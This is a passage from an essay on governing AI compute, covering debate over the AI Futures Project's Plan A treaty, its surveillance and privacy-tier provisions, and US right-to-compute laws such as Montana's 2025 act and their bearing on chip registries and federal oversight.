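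A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that somebody might discover a method efficient enough to train superhuman AI on modest hardware, where inspectors in large data centres would miss it. The reader wanted to forbid researchers from sharing new methods. Kokotajlo replied that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. Another commenter favoured a variant that limits the supply of compute and puts less effort into slowing algorithmic progress, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Limiting supply would leave an overseer fewer chips to find, but it would also make chips harder for small owners to buy.

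### Surveillance under Plan A

The same critical essay warns that Plan A could lead to extreme surveillance. Its monitoring equipment would let governments read what passes between people and AI systems, and in the scenario nearly all business, engineering and politics depends on AI. The plan does reserve some compute for services that keep no record of users' conversations, in three tiers:

| Privacy of the service | Maximum compute (H100-equivalents) |
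|---|---|
| Guaranteed to keep no records | 100,000 |
| Keeps no records in most cases | 100 million |
| No such promise | 100 billion |

If all three tiers were full, only about one chip in a million would offer the guarantee. The plan would also ban new advanced models that anyone can download, so people couldn't run a recent model privately on their own chips. The critic adds that nothing would force either government to respect even these limits.

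Kokotajlo replied in the discussion that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on downloadable models and with a much larger private share. One reader feared that lifting the ban would help terrorists create pandemics. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen eventually, but that better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

Another commenter noted that the American government can already obtain conversations from AI companies, and that companies in different countries might compete to prove they weren't spying. Someone replied that officials currently need a reason to demand particular records, and have to lie if they lack one, but wouldn't have to ask if they had direct access to the hardware.

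This is the strongest objection for owners who want compute as protection against their own government, and the concessions only partly address it. An overseer looking for large training runs has little need to read conversations with finished models. A narrower system could record how much training each cluster had done without reading those conversations, but it would reveal less about misuse.

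### Right-to-compute laws

American states have begun to limit oversight by giving people a legal right to own and use computing equipment. The first was Montana, whose governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The act requires state and local restrictions on private ownership or lawful use of this equipment to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". It defines such an interest as one of the highest order that no less restrictive measure can serve.

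The act protects "computational resources" of any size, including hardware, software, networks and services. But it restrains only the state, its counties, its cities and other local bodies, and it leaves federal law unaffected. It therefore doesn't protect an owner against a president who controls a federal off switch, or against a cloud company that cuts off a customer. It also doesn't give compute to anyone who can't afford it.

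Critics worry that right-to-compute laws will mainly help corporations by limiting what state and local governments can do about AI projects, according to Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US*. The article adds that Montana's act is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation that drafts legislation for the states. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* presents the right as a response to government restrictions on privately owned computing. A right that covers large companies and households equally does nothing to disperse ownership.

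Supporters of dispersed ownership think the danger lies in requiring official permission. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault give the example of a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server. They also object to California's failed SB 1047 because they think a threshold that affects only the largest developers sets a precedent for lower thresholds. They would rather punish harmful conduct than regulate computing capacity. Punishment works for fraud, where a court can act afterwards, but it would provide no warning of a training run that causes irreversible harm.

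Other states have moved more slowly. Barkley and Chinault list bills introduced in Ohio and South Carolina. New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment on the subject in 2025. A later bill there also failed to become law. It went to interim study after a Senate vote in May, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026).

A simple chip registry would probably be lawful in Montana. The act covers only measures that restrict the common or intended use of computing equipment, and owners who report their name and number of chips can go on using them. A ban on renting out or repairing unregistered chips would be less clearly lawful because it does restrict use, so the state would have to show a compelling interest. The act's examples of such interests include fraud, harmful deepfakes and risk plans for critical infrastructure that AI controls, but not dangerous training runs. However,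 the list is open-ended, and the preamble acknowledges concern that some powerful computing may threaten public health and safety. A registry that began at 16 chips would be easier to defend as narrowly tailored than one that included every household.

Renewable licences would face a harder test, since the act explicitly covers permits and conditions. The test would not apply to a federal registry or licence, and a treaty like Plan A would operate through federal law. Owners who want protection from a national overseer would therefore need limits in the federal law that created it. Congress could forbid officials to use the registry for any other purpose, require a warrant before they entered a home, and let owners appeal against a shutdown. It could also make the overseer's powers expire every two years unless Congress voted to renew them. At the sixfold rate, an exemption for owners of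 up to 1,000 chips would be out of date within two years, so Congress would have to reconsider the law about that often anyway.
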